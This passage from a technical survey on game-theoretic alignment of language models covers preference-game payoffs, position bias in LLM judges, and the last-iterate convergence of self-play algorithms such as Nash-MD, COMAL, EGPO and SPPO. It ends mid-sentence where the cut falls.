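### Other payoffs from the same preferences

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu et al., 2025) studies games with payoffs more general than win rates. The first player receives the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) for some function Ψ, and the second player receives minus that amount. These games are zero-sum for every Ψ, but only some are symmetric. Setting Ψ(t) = t gives the preference game. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, setting Ψ(t) to the log-odds log(t/(1 − t)) gives the difference r(y) − r(y'), so each player maximises its own reward, as in RLHF.

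Shi and colleagues determine which functions Ψ give the first player's equilibrium policy three properties, assuming that no two responses tie exactly. One property involves the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. In the A, B, C game, all three responses belong to the Smith set. All three properties require Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2, so that losing a comparison always gives a lower payoff than tying. The table lists the additional requirements for each property. The last two rows also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

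| Equilibrium policy | Further condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2 |
| Also mixes responses if there is none | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |
| Never gives a response outside the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |

The first condition works because a policy that always gives the Condorcet winner earns at least Ψ(1/2) against any opponent, while every other policy earns less than Ψ(1/2) against that policy.

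For the second condition, suppose the first player copies the opponent's mixture. Each pair of responses occurs equally often in both orders, and the payoffs from the two orders sum to at least 2Ψ(1/2), so the first player's average payoff is at least Ψ(1/2). By the minimax theorem, some policy guarantees an expected payoff of at least Ψ(1/2) without knowing the opponent's mixture. When there is no Condorcet winner, no single response can guarantee this, because some other response beats it.

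Under the third condition, subtracting Ψ(1/2) from every payoff makes the game symmetric. The squared payoff Ψ(t) = t² meets the second condition but not the third. An example with six responses, three in a top group and three in a bottom group, shows what goes wrong. Within each group, the responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9. Every response in the top group beats every response in the bottom group with probability 0.51, so the top group is the Smith set.

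Squaring raises the first player's average payoff when contests are lopsided. That average is (0.81 + 0.25 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.36 when both players use the same group, but only 0.26 or 0.24 when they use different groups. The first player therefore tries to match the opponent's group, and the opponent tries to avoid a match. At equilibrium, the first player gives responses from the bottom group about 45% of the time, although each of these loses to every response in the top group.

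The log-odds payoff satisfies the third condition. In the A, B, C game, it changes A's lead over B to 0.41, B's lead over C to 2.20 and C's lead over A to 0.85. Since each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, the equilibrium plays A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.64, 0.25 and 0.12, instead of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. This policy can't lose when scored by average log-odds, but an opponent that always answers C beats it 53% of the time. Log-odds also magnify small errors in estimates of near-unanimous preferences, since 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.9% becomes 6.9.

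Shi and colleagues treat a learned preference model as another such transformation of people's true preferences. On this view, the equilibrium policy still selects the Condorcet winner if the model gets the size of every majority wrong, provided that it never reverses one and gives identical responses 1/2. This condition is easier to meet when majorities are large, since a small error can reverse a 51 to 49 majority. The mixing probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities, so errors can change them even when no majority is reversed. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) addresses such errors by maximising the worst-case win rate when an adversary can alter the preference probabilities within a fixed budget. Its method made policies more robust to these changes in small games and in language-model fine-tuning, and the policies still performed well without the changes.

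### Why no payoff reproduces a target distribution

Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the equilibrium policy always gives the highest-scoring response, whether the payoffs are win rates or log-odds. Some researchers would prefer a policy that gives each response with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If 51% of people prefer the first of two responses, this policy gives it 51% of the time. Matching preferences is more attractive for matters of taste than for factual questions, where it would give a wrong answer in proportion to its popularity.

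Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff can make such a target the unique equilibrium policy in general. Let π* be the target, with a positive probability for each of n responses. They assume that the payoff for response i against a different response j is f(π*ᵢ/π*ⱼ), where f is smooth, and that identical responses pay a constant k. Neither f nor k can depend on the target or on n. This covers every smooth function of Bradley-Terry preferences, which depend only on the ratio of the two target probabilities. The proof runs as follows:

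1. If π* is the only equilibrium policy, it must earn the same against every response. Otherwise, a slightly different policy would do equally well. The sum of k · π*ⱼ and all the terms π*ᵢ · f(π*ᵢ/π*ⱼ) with i ≠ j must therefore be the same for every j.
2. This has to hold for every target. Moving a little probability between two responses, and comparing the change in the sum for two others, leaves an equation for f alone. Its smooth solutions are f(z) = a · log z + b + d/z.
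3. With this f, the part of the sum that varies with j is (k + (n − 1)d − b) · π*ⱼ − a · log π*ⱼ. For this to be the same for every j and every target, a must be 0 and b must equal k + (n − 1)d.
4. If d isn't 0, the payoff depends on n, which the assumptions forbid. If d is 0, every payoff equals k, so every policy is an equilibrium policy and π* isn't unique.

Shi and colleagues reach the same conclusion but eliminate the logarithm a step earlier, by taking a limit. A payoff that depends on n, the number of options, can reproduce the target. Such a payoff might be useful when there are few options, but for a language model n is the number of possible texts, which is very large.

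The theorem doesn't cover games with a KL penalty, which can reach the target. With Bradley-Terry preferences, log-odds payoffs, τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the closed form for RLHF gives an equilibrium policy proportional to exp(r(y)), which is exactly the target. However, a uniform reference policy is impractical because almost all possible texts are gibberish. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could reach the target, and what the target should be when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

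### Judges that favour a position

Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee antisymmetry, including the one that Munos and colleagues trained. When a language model acts as judge, it reads one response before the other, and the order can affect its choice.

A uniform bonus for the first response is harmless. If coming first always adds 0.05 to a response's probability of winning, even against an identical response, every entry in the payoff table rises by 0.05 and no player has a reason to change policy. The value of the game to a player whose responses always come first rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

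A bonus that depends on the response can change an equilibrium policy. Suppose that in the A, B, C game only B gains 0.05 from coming first. If the first player's response always comes first and a single verdict settles each contest, the game keeps its constant sum but loses its symmetry. The first player's equilibrium policy is still 4/7, 2/7, 1/7, and it wins about 51.4% of the time. The second player's equilibrium policy changes to 9/14, 2/7, 1/14.

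A model that trains against itself, with its own response always first, also has the equilibrium 9/14, 2/7, 1/14. The bonus for B makes the policy answer A more often, because A is the response that beats B. But if the bonus exceeds 0.1, B scores higher than A even when the opponent answers B, and the policy always answers B although 60% of people prefer A to B.

A uniform bonus is also unrealistic for lopsided pairs, since no probability can exceed 1. Coming first might instead multiply a response's odds of winning. If it multiplies them by 2.7, self-play on win rates has an equilibrium of about 63% A, 20% B and 16% C. With log-odds payoffs, the same bias adds 1 to every payoff and doesn't change the equilibrium.

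Measurements suggest the bias is uneven. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked six language models to compare school texts and student essays in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same school text both times for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in human ratings, but only 66% of the closest pairs. When its choice changed with the order, it favoured the first text 97% of the time for school texts, but only 3% for essays. A correction fitted to one dataset could therefore worsen the bias on another.

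In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human verdicts. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. Two judges had a bias above 10 points even though they almost always repeated their verdicts when asked again, so repeating a question in the same order doesn't reveal the bias.

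A low average can also hide biases that cancel out, and results vary by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 4.1 points on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where three judges compared summaries, it had by far the strongest bias. It chose the second position in both orders in 794 of its 908 cases counted as biased. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset of long texts.

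### Asking in both orders

The usual repair is to ask the judge in both orders and average the results. If Q(y, y') is the probability that the judge picks y when y comes first, the repaired preference is

P(y ≻ y') = (Q(y, y') + 1 − Q(y', y))/2.

This expression and the same expression with y and y' exchanged sum to exactly 1, so it is antisymmetric whatever the bias. Computing it takes twice as many queries. Choosing the order at random gives the same result on average with one query, but with more noise.

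Averaging the two orders doesn't necessarily recover the true preference. The bonus for coming first cancels completely if every response gets it equally, but half of it remains if only one response does. For example, if only B gains 0.05 from coming first, the repaired model still overstates B's chances against A and C by 0.025. If the judge makes the same error in both orders, for example because it prefers confident falsehoods, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

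Many judges name a winner instead of giving a probability. If such a judge changes its choice when the answers are swapped, the average over the two orders is 1/2, a tie. Brocai and Becker interpret these reversals mostly as indecision about close pairs, which has little effect on an overall ranking. A tie on a close pair can matter more in a preference game. If the judge reverses itself on A and B but consistently picks B over C and C over A, then any policy that never answers C and answers B at least half the time is an equilibrium policy. One such policy always answers B, even though people prefer A to B by 60 to 40.

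Some judges can also declare a tie. Giving each side half a point preserves the constant sum, but the result still depends on position unless the judge declares the same ties in both orders. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertisements, eight judges could choose either response or a tie. Their verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders in 31% of cases on average, and in 24% for the most stable judge.

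In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used the both-orders repair during training. Their model, a version of Gemma 4 that they call 4B, wrote eight arguments about each moral dilemma and judged all 28 pairs in both orders. If the verdict reversed when the order was swapped, they scored the pair as a tie. They then converted the verdicts into a score for each argument using the Rao-Kupper model, an extension of Bradley-Terry that can use tied comparisons. Because each argument gets a single score, the Rao-Kupper model can't represent cycles.

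They also tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. The judge reversed itself on about 30% of pairs before training and 38.5% after. It also declared outright ties more often, so the share of pairs with no winner rose from 33.5% to 47%. On pairs that it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with the human ratings about 82% of the time in both cases. Scoring reversals as ties kept the comparisons antisymmetric, but after training nearly half of them gave no information about which argument was better.

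## Algorithms that approach the equilibrium

When a model trains against itself, the average of its successive policies approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy can move steadily away from it. Developers deploy the latest policy, so researchers have looked for algorithms with last-iterate convergence, meaning that the latest policy also approaches the equilibrium. Some of these algorithms reach only the regularised equilibrium, while others reach the equilibrium of the original game.

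### Why self-play circles the equilibrium

The simplest self-play rule is multiplicative weights. In each round t, it multiplies the probability of every response y by exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)), where P(y ≻ π_t) is y's win rate against the current policy and η is the learning rate. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose we start the A, B, C game from the uniform policy. A, B and C win 46.7%, 60% and 43.3% of the time against it, so one step with η = 1 changes their probabilities to about 0.322, 0.367 and 0.311. The equilibrium probabilities are 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, so A and B have moved further from their equilibrium values. The KL divergence from the equilibrium, KL(π* ‖ π_t), rises from about 0.143 to 0.146.

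The same thing happens from any other starting point in this game. The reason follows from an identity that Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, use to analyse a different algorithm. Let m_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 be y's margin against the current policy. The update is then

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η · m_t(y) − log Z_t,

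where Z_t is the average of exp(η · m_t(y)) over responses drawn from π_t.

1. If we average the margins over responses from π*, we get 0, because every response in this game earns exactly 1/2 against π*. The divergence from π* therefore changes by log Z_t and nothing else.
2. If we average the margins over responses from π_t, we also get 0, because a policy wins half the time against itself. The exponential function curves upwards, so Z_t is greater than 1 unless all the margins are 0, which happens only at the equilibrium.

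So every step increases the divergence. The policy first shifts towards B, which beats C, then towards A, which beats B, then towards C, which beats A. Near the equilibrium, a circuit takes about 59 steps with η = 1, and the divergence nearly doubles per circuit. With η = 0.1, a circuit takes about 590 steps, and the divergence grows by only 7%.

The average policy still converges because the errors cancel out over a circuit. If the steps are very small, the policy returns to where it started, so log π(y) has no net change and y's margins over the circuit average to 0. Every response therefore wins with probability exactly 1/2 against the average of the policies in the circuit, so that average is an equilibrium policy. For larger steps, the no-regret argument from the previous section applies. With n responses and a learning rate suited to the number of rounds T, the standard regret bound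 gives the average policy a duality gap of at most √(2 ln n / T). With three responses, this guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 22,000 rounds.

Using the average policy would mean storing every earlier model and picking one at random for each prompt. Averaging the models' weights avoids this storage, but a network's outputs aren't a linear function of its weights, so the result generally differs from the average policy. Munos and colleagues tried a moving average of the weights as an approximation, which has no convergence guarantee.

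Several practical methods behave like multiplicative weights. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) simulated a game with three responses, where each is preferred to the next in a cycle, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Both the self-play method of Wu and colleagues, described earlier, and an iterative version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) cycled around the equilibrium. DPO is a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

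### Nash-MD

Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, stops the drift by pulling the policy back towards the reference policy in every round. "MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods that includes multiplicative weights. Each round has two steps.

First, the algorithm forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

π_t^mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − η_t τ) · π_ref(y)^(η_t τ).

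Here τ is the strength of the KL penalty and η_t is the learning rate in round t. For example, suppose the current policy gives the first of two responses odds of 9 to 1, and the reference policy gives both equal probability. If η_t τ = 0.1, the mixture's odds are 9^0.9, or about 7.2 to 1.

Second, the algorithm takes a multiplicative-weights step from the mixture, with the mixture also as the opponent:

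π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^mix(y) · exp(η_t · P(y ≻ π_t^mix)).

Munos and colleagues prove that if η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the policy after T rounds satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)),

where π*_τ is the regularised equilibrium. With this schedule, the exponent on the reference policy is 1 in round 0, 2/3 in round 1 and 1/2 in round 2, and it keeps falling towards zero. The bound applies to the last policy, and the algorithm stores only the current policy and the reference.

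The proof tracks how far the policy is from π*_τ:

1. Moving to the mixture reduces the divergence from π*_τ by the fraction η_t τ. It also adds η_t τ · (KL(π*_τ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_t^mix ‖ π_ref)), which can be positive or negative.
2. The multiplicative-weights step adds at most η_t · (1/2 − P(π*_τ ≻ π_t^mix)), plus an error of at most 2η_t². The error is the outward drift that ruins plain self-play.
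3. The two extra terms add up to η_t times 1/2 minus the penalised payoff of π*_τ against the mixture. At the regularised equilibrium this payoff is at least 1/2 against any opponent, so the total is at most zero and we can drop it.

This leaves KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η_t τ) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η_t². The first term reduces the divergence by an amount proportional to η_t, and the second adds an amount proportional to η_t², so the reduction is larger when the learning rate is small enough. With a constant rate η, the bound falls geometrically to a floor of 2η/τ. The decreasing schedule removes this floor, but the bound then falls more slowly, at a rate of 1/T.

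The opponent is the mixture because step 1 of the proof produces the mixture's own divergence from the reference, which equals the opponent's penalty in the regularised game.

### Playing the current policy instead

Online mirror descent on the regularised game is almost the same algorithm. It starts from the same mixture but uses the current policy as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

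The usual regret analysis covers only the average of the policies, and Munos and colleagues don't expect the last policy to converge. They cite a proof that it does for a version of this update designed for multi-turn conversations. But the convergence speed in that proof depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response it can produce, which is tiny for a language model.

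Liu and colleagues give a better bound. If η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), each step multiplies the bound on the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by 1 − ητ/2. Researchers call this linear convergence because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. In the A, B, C game with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, this bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 within about 220 steps, compared with 80,000 for Nash-MD's bound. Both figures are upper limits, so Nash-MD may not be hundreds of times slower in practice.

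So self-play can converge without the special opponent if the learning rate is small compared with the penalty, but without a penalty it doesn't converge at any learning rate.

### The cost of the penalty

The regularised equilibrium doesn't guarantee a 50% win rate, and the table shows how far it falls short in the A, B, C game with a uniform reference policy. The last column gives the number of rounds after which Nash-MD's theorem guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01.

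| τ | Probabilities of A, B and C | Lowest win rate against any opponent | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.326, 0.366, 0.308 | 40.9% | about 800 |
| 0.1 | 0.418, 0.434, 0.148 | 48.3% | about 80,000 |
| 0 | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 | 50% | no guarantee |

In both penalised games, the most damaging opponent always answers B. Reducing τ by a factor of 10 removes most of the bias here but makes the guaranteed convergence 100 times slower.

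The bias also depends on the reference policy. Suppose that 60% of people prefer X to Y but the reference policy gives X only 1% of the time. X's payoff is 0.1 higher than Y's against any opponent, so the regularised equilibrium multiplies the reference policy's odds of X by exp(0.1/τ). With τ = 0.1, that factor is about 2.7, so the equilibrium policy still gives X less than 3% of the time and wins only about 40% of comparisons with a policy that always gives X. With τ = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000 and the equilibrium policy almost always gives X.

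The bias may sometimes be worth accepting, because without the penalty the policy is more exposed to the preference model's errors about unfamiliar responses.

### Moving the reference policy

COMAL, short for Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm, keeps the penalty but repeatedly updates the reference policy. Each round, it solves the regularised game and makes the solution the new reference policy. It can use any algorithm for the regularised game to find that solution.

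If each regularised game is solved exactly, the new policy satisfies

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/τ).

This looks like multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1/τ, except that it uses win rates against the new policy π_{t+1} rather than the old one, which reverses the drift. If we repeat the earlier calculation with margins against π_{t+1}, the divergence from π* again changes by log Z, but 1/Z is now the average of exp(−m_{t+1}(y)/τ) over responses from π_{t+1}. The margins average to 0 under π_{t+1}, so 1/Z is at least 1 and log Z is at most 0. The divergence falls by exactly KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t), so it keeps falling as long as the policy keeps changing.

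In the A, B, C game with τ = 0.1, the first round starts from the uniform policy and gives probabilities of 0.418, 0.434 and 0.148, the regularised equilibrium in the table. The second gives about 0.523, 0.384 and 0.093. The KL divergence from the original equilibrium falls from 0.143 to 0.054 and then to 0.027. The lowest win rate rises to 48.3% in the first round but slips to 48.0% in the second. A policy can therefore get closer to equilibrium in KL divergence while becoming slightly easier to exploit, so convergence proofs usually track the divergence.

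Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL's last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game for any τ above zero, but they give no rate of convergence. They also assume that each round is solved exactly and that the game has a full-support equilibrium, meaning one that gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce.

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), which Wang and others introduced in 2024, takes a similar approach. It pulls the current policy towards a reference policy, called the magnet. While the magnet is fixed, the policy converges linearly to the equilibrium of the regularised game. The algorithm periodically resets the magnet to the current policy, which moves the policy towards the equilibrium of the original game.

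Later papers differ on how fast MPO reaches the original equilibrium. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, list it as getting there only eventually, with no bound on the number of steps. Chen and colleagues, including Zhou, Fazel and Du, list a bound on the number of steps that grows like 1/ε² to reach a duality gap of ε.

### Looking one step ahead

COMAL's update can't be computed directly, because the new policy appears on both sides. Extragradient methods approximate it by guessing the new policy first. In EGPO, each round starts from the same mixture as Nash-MD:

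1. The trial step plays against the current policy: π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ π_t^mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).
2. The real step goes back to the mixture and plays against the trial policy: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2})).

The trial step is the same as a step of online mirror descent. In the A, B, C game with η = 1 and no penalty, it again moves the uniform policy to probabilities of 0.322, 0.367 and 0.311. Against this trial policy, A does slightly better than it did against the uniform policy, and B and C do slightly worse. The real step therefore moves from the uniform policy to 0.326, 0.367 and 0.308. This lowers the divergence from the equilibrium by about 0.003, whereas the plain mirror descent step raised it by about the same amount.

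Zhou and colleagues prove that, after T rounds of EGPO with exact updates, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most (1 − ητ)^T times its initial value. EGPO's advantage over online mirror descent appears when the penalty is weak, because plain self-play needs η to shrink with τ to keep the drift from overwhelming the penalty, and EGPO doesn't. For three responses and τ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a reduction of about 0.14% per round, compared with 0.01% for online mirror descent. Each EGPO round needs two sets of win rates, so the saving is about half the ratio of these figures. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, EGPO's lead was also greatest with the weakest penalty they tried, and online mirror descent did about as well with stronger ones.

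EGPO can also approximate the original equilibrium without changing the reference policy. The developer picks a target duality gap ε in advance, uses a uniform reference policy, and sets τ = ε/(4 ln n), where n is the number of responses. This makes the bias smaller than the target, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. For ε = 0.01 and three responses, τ is about 0.0023. The algorithm still converges to a regularised equilibrium, so a developer who wants a smaller gap has to start again with a smaller τ.

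### Adding a second anchor

The proximal point method makes each game easier to solve by adding a second KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the previous round's solution. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the regularised preference game. The penalty towards the original reference policy has weight τ, and the penalty towards the previous policy has weight τ/s, where s is a step size. Because the method keeps the original reference policy, it reaches the regularised equilibrium, whereas COMAL replaces that policy and reaches the equilibrium of the unregularised game.

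For example, if τ = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the penalty towards the previous policy is 1 and the total penalty is 1.1. This strong penalty makes each game easy to solve by self-play, but each round reduces the bound on the divergence by only about 5%. With s = 1, the total penalty is 0.2 and each round reduces the bound by a third, but the games are harder to solve. In general, each round divides the bound by 1 + s/2, until the bound reaches a floor that depends on how accurately the developer solves each game.

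Unlike most of this literature, Tiapkin and colleagues analysed training as gradient steps on a model's parameters, using sampled comparisons. For plain self-play, their proof requires a penalty above a threshold that depends on how sharply the policy responds to changes in its parameters. They don't know whether the threshold is necessary or only a product of the proof. Adding the second anchor removes this requirement without changing how the numbers of updates and comparisons scale. In the simplest case, with one prompt and a separate parameter for each response, bringing the penalised payoff within ε of its guaranteed value takes roughly 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons. With many prompts and a more general policy, their bounds rise to 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons.

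### Reusing the last round's results

Optimistic methods get the benefit of looking ahead without computing a second set of win rates. They predict that the next opponent will be much like the last one, so they reuse the previous round's win rates for the trial step. In optimistic multiplicative weights, the successive trial policies follow a simple rule. Write m_t for the margins against trial policy t. Then

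log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + 2η · m_t(y) − η · m_{t−1}(y) + a constant.

Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the latest margins twice and subtracts the previous ones. If a response's margin is falling, the rule reacts before the margin turns negative, which damps the circling. Near the equilibrium of the A, B, C game with η = 1, plain multiplicative weights increases the divergence by about 1.1% per step, and the optimistic version reduces it by about as much.

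ONPO (Zhang et al., 2025) applies optimistic mirror descent to the original game. The number of rounds its average policy needs to reach a duality gap of ε grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary mirror descent. Reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 10 times as many rounds, instead of 100 times. The guarantee doesn't cover the policy from the last round.

Chen and colleagues prove that the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly to the original equilibrium without a KL penalty. They assume that a full-support equilibrium exists and that η times the largest margin is below 1/2. In the A, B, C game, the largest margin is 0.4, so η must be below 1.25.

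Linear convergence begins only after a burn-in period. A response that the equilibrium includes may have become very rare under the policy, and its probability then takes many steps to recover, even if the response wins most of its comparisons. Meanwhile, the policy can stay near the equilibrium of a smaller game that excludes this response, and the divergence hardly falls. Chen and colleagues' main technical contribution is a bound on how long the policy takes to move away from that smaller game's equilibrium.

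Both the burn-in and the later speed depend on the game, especially on p, the lowest probability in the equilibrium that the algorithm approaches. The burn-in bound that Wei and others proved in 2020 includes a factor of exp(4 ln n / p), which is about 2 × 10^13 in the A, B, C game, where p = 1/7. The new bound replaces this factor with 1/p⁶, which is about 118,000. Chen and colleagues say that neither their burn-in bound nor their rate is tight. No single rate can cover every game, because a 2024 result they cite shows that optimistic multiplicative weights can be arbitrarily slow even in games where each player has only two moves.

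### How the guarantees compare

The table lists what each theorem guarantees when preferences and updates are exact. In it, n is the number of responses, and "roughly" means up to logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Equilibrium reached | Policy that converges | Speed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Original | Average | Gap ≤ √(2 ln n / T) | η suited to T |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | KL ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | Decreasing η |
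| Online mirror descent with penalty | Regularised | Last | Linear, factor 1 − ητ/2 | η ≤ τ/(τ² + 0.5) |
| COMAL | Original | Last | No rate | Full-support equilibrium |
| MPO, fixed magnet | Regularised | Last | Linear, factor 1/(1 + ητ) | Magnet stays fixed |
| MPO, moving magnet | Original | Last | No rate, or roughly 1/ε² rounds | Accounts differ |
| EGPO | Regularised | Last | Linear, factor 1 − ητ | η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1) |
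| EGPO, small τ | Within ε of original | Last | Roughly 1/(ηε) rounds | Uniform reference, ε chosen in advance |
| Proximal point | Regularised | Last | Linear, factor 1/(1 + s/2) per game | Each game solved accurately |
| ONPO | Original | Average | Roughly 1/ε rounds | Optimistic updates |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Last | Linear after a burn-in | Full-support equilibrium |

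### The number of responses

The theorems cover games with a finite number of responses, n. Nash-MD's bound doesn't depend on n, but some of the other bounds are useless at the scale of a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible responses of 500 tokens. The bound for multiplicative weights depends on ln n, which is about 5,800, so guaranteeing a duality gap of 0.1 would take over a million rounds. EGPO's theorem requires a learning rate below 1/(2n), which is so small that the policy would never visibly move.

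The full-support assumption is also a serious restriction. A language model gives some probability to almost any string of tokens, so a full-support equilibrium would have to include gibberish that loses to every sensible answer. Even among sensible answers, such equilibria are rare. Each of the n responses must win with probability exactly 1/2 against the mixture, which is impossible for almost all sets of margins when n is even. If n is odd and the margins are independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative, a full-support equilibrium exists with probability 2^(1−n), which is 1/4 for three responses and 1/1,024 for eleven. Chen and colleagues built most of their test games to have a full-support equilibrium.

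An algorithm may still converge when the equilibrium lacks full support, meaning that it omits some responses. For COMAL with exact steps, the divergence then falls at least as fast as it does with full support, because an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time. The theorem of Wei and others covers optimistic multiplicative weights whenever the equilibrium is unique, with or without full support, but its constants are exponential.

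### Inexact preferences

Most of these theorems assume the preference probabilities are known. If a preference model's estimate for every pair is within δ of the true probability, the equilibrium policy computed from those estimates still wins at least 1/2 − δ of the time against any opponent. An error of five percentage points lowers the guarantee from 50% to 45%. With errors that large, reducing the duality gap from 0.01 to 0.0001 gains little, so the quality of the comparisons may matter more than whether an algorithm converges at a linear or a polynomial rate.

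Random noise is easier to handle than systematic error. Zhou and colleagues show that noise with variance σ² doesn't change EGPO's convergence rate but adds a floor of 4σ² ln(3n)/τ to the expected divergence, so noise does more harm when the penalty is weak. Their analysis assumes an independent noisy estimate for every possible response in each round, but a developer can sample only a few responses. Tiapkin and colleagues analyse sampled comparisons, but their theorem requires batches that grow during training.

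### Inexact updates

The formulas in this literature mostly treat a policy as a table with a separate entry for each response. When the policy is a neural network, gradient descent only approximates each update, and the errors can accumulate if each round has only a few gradient steps. The version of Nash-MD that Munos and colleagues used for language models takes a single gradient step where the theorem assumes an exact solution.

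It also mixes the two policies one token at a time, because mixing them over whole responses takes too much computation. The two methods can give different results. Suppose that both policies start a response with "yes" or "no" equally often and stop after "yes". After "no", each policy adds one of two words. The current policy picks the first word 90% of the time, and the reference policy picks it 10% of the time. An equal geometric mixture over whole responses gives "yes" 62.5% of the time, because the policies differ in how they continue after "no". Mixing token by token gives "yes" 50% of the time. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

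Small simulations show how much these approximations can matter. Chen and colleagues tested games with 10 and 100 responses, using ten gradient steps to approximate each update that the theory defines as an exact optimum. MPO, ONPO and the method of Wu and colleagues all failed to converge, even after an extensive search over settings. EGPO and optimistic multiplicative weights avoid approximating an optimum because their updates can be written as single gradient steps, but the exact form samples responses uniformly. For a language model, nearly all such samples would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues sampled from the current model at a high temperature instead. Tiapkin and colleagues simulated a game where preferences varied with the prompt and a network chose the responses. They found that EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise training, while their own method, which adds a second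 anchor, came closest to the regularised equilibrium.

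## Training language models on the preference game

The update rules in the previous section give a new probability to every possible response, but a language model stores parameters rather than a list of these probabilities. Researchers therefore turn each rule into a loss, a number that gradient descent reduces by adjusting the parameters. They choose the loss so that the updated policy minimizes it.

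### A squared loss from multiplicative weights

SPPO, short for Self-Play Preference Optimization, is the method that Wu and colleagues derived from multiplicative weights. In logarithms, the update for each response y is

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

Here Z_t is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses from π_t, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Wu and colleagues turn this equation into a loss in three steps:

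1. They treat it as a regression problem. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over responses from π_t. If the model can represent the exact update, the loss is zero there.
2. They estimate y's win rate by drawing K responses from π_t and averaging the preference model's probabilities that y beats each one.
3. They replace log Z_t with η/2, because estimating it would take more samples and comparisons.

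The result is

loss = average of [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]²,

where P̂ is the estimated win rate. The target is an increase in probability for responses that win more than half the time and a decrease for the rest.

The approximation is accurate if every response's win rate is close to 1/2. Otherwise log Z_t is larger than η/2, for the same reason that plain self-play drifts away from the equilibrium. In the A, B, C game with a uniform policy and η = 1, log Z_t is 0.503, close to the approximate value of 0.5. But Wu and colleagues used η = 1,000 for language models. At that value, log Z_t in the same game is about 599, while the approximation gives 500. The exact update would roughly triple B's probability, from one third to almost 1, but the target in the loss is e^100 times the starting probability, which no policy can reach.

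This probably matters less than it seems, because Wu and colleagues made one pass over about 20,000 prompts per round at a low learning rate, so the model is unlikely to have come near its targets. At the start of a round, π equals π_t and the log-ratio is zero, so the first gradient step changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its margin. Wu and colleagues point out that this step is close to a policy gradient, the standard reinforcement learning update, with the win rate as the reward.

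### Losses for pairs of responses

Subtracting the update equation for one response from the equation for another removes Z_t altogether. Let g(y) = log(π(y)/π_t(y)) be the change in y's log-probability, and let h(y, y') = g(y) − g(y'). The multiplicative-weights update satisfies

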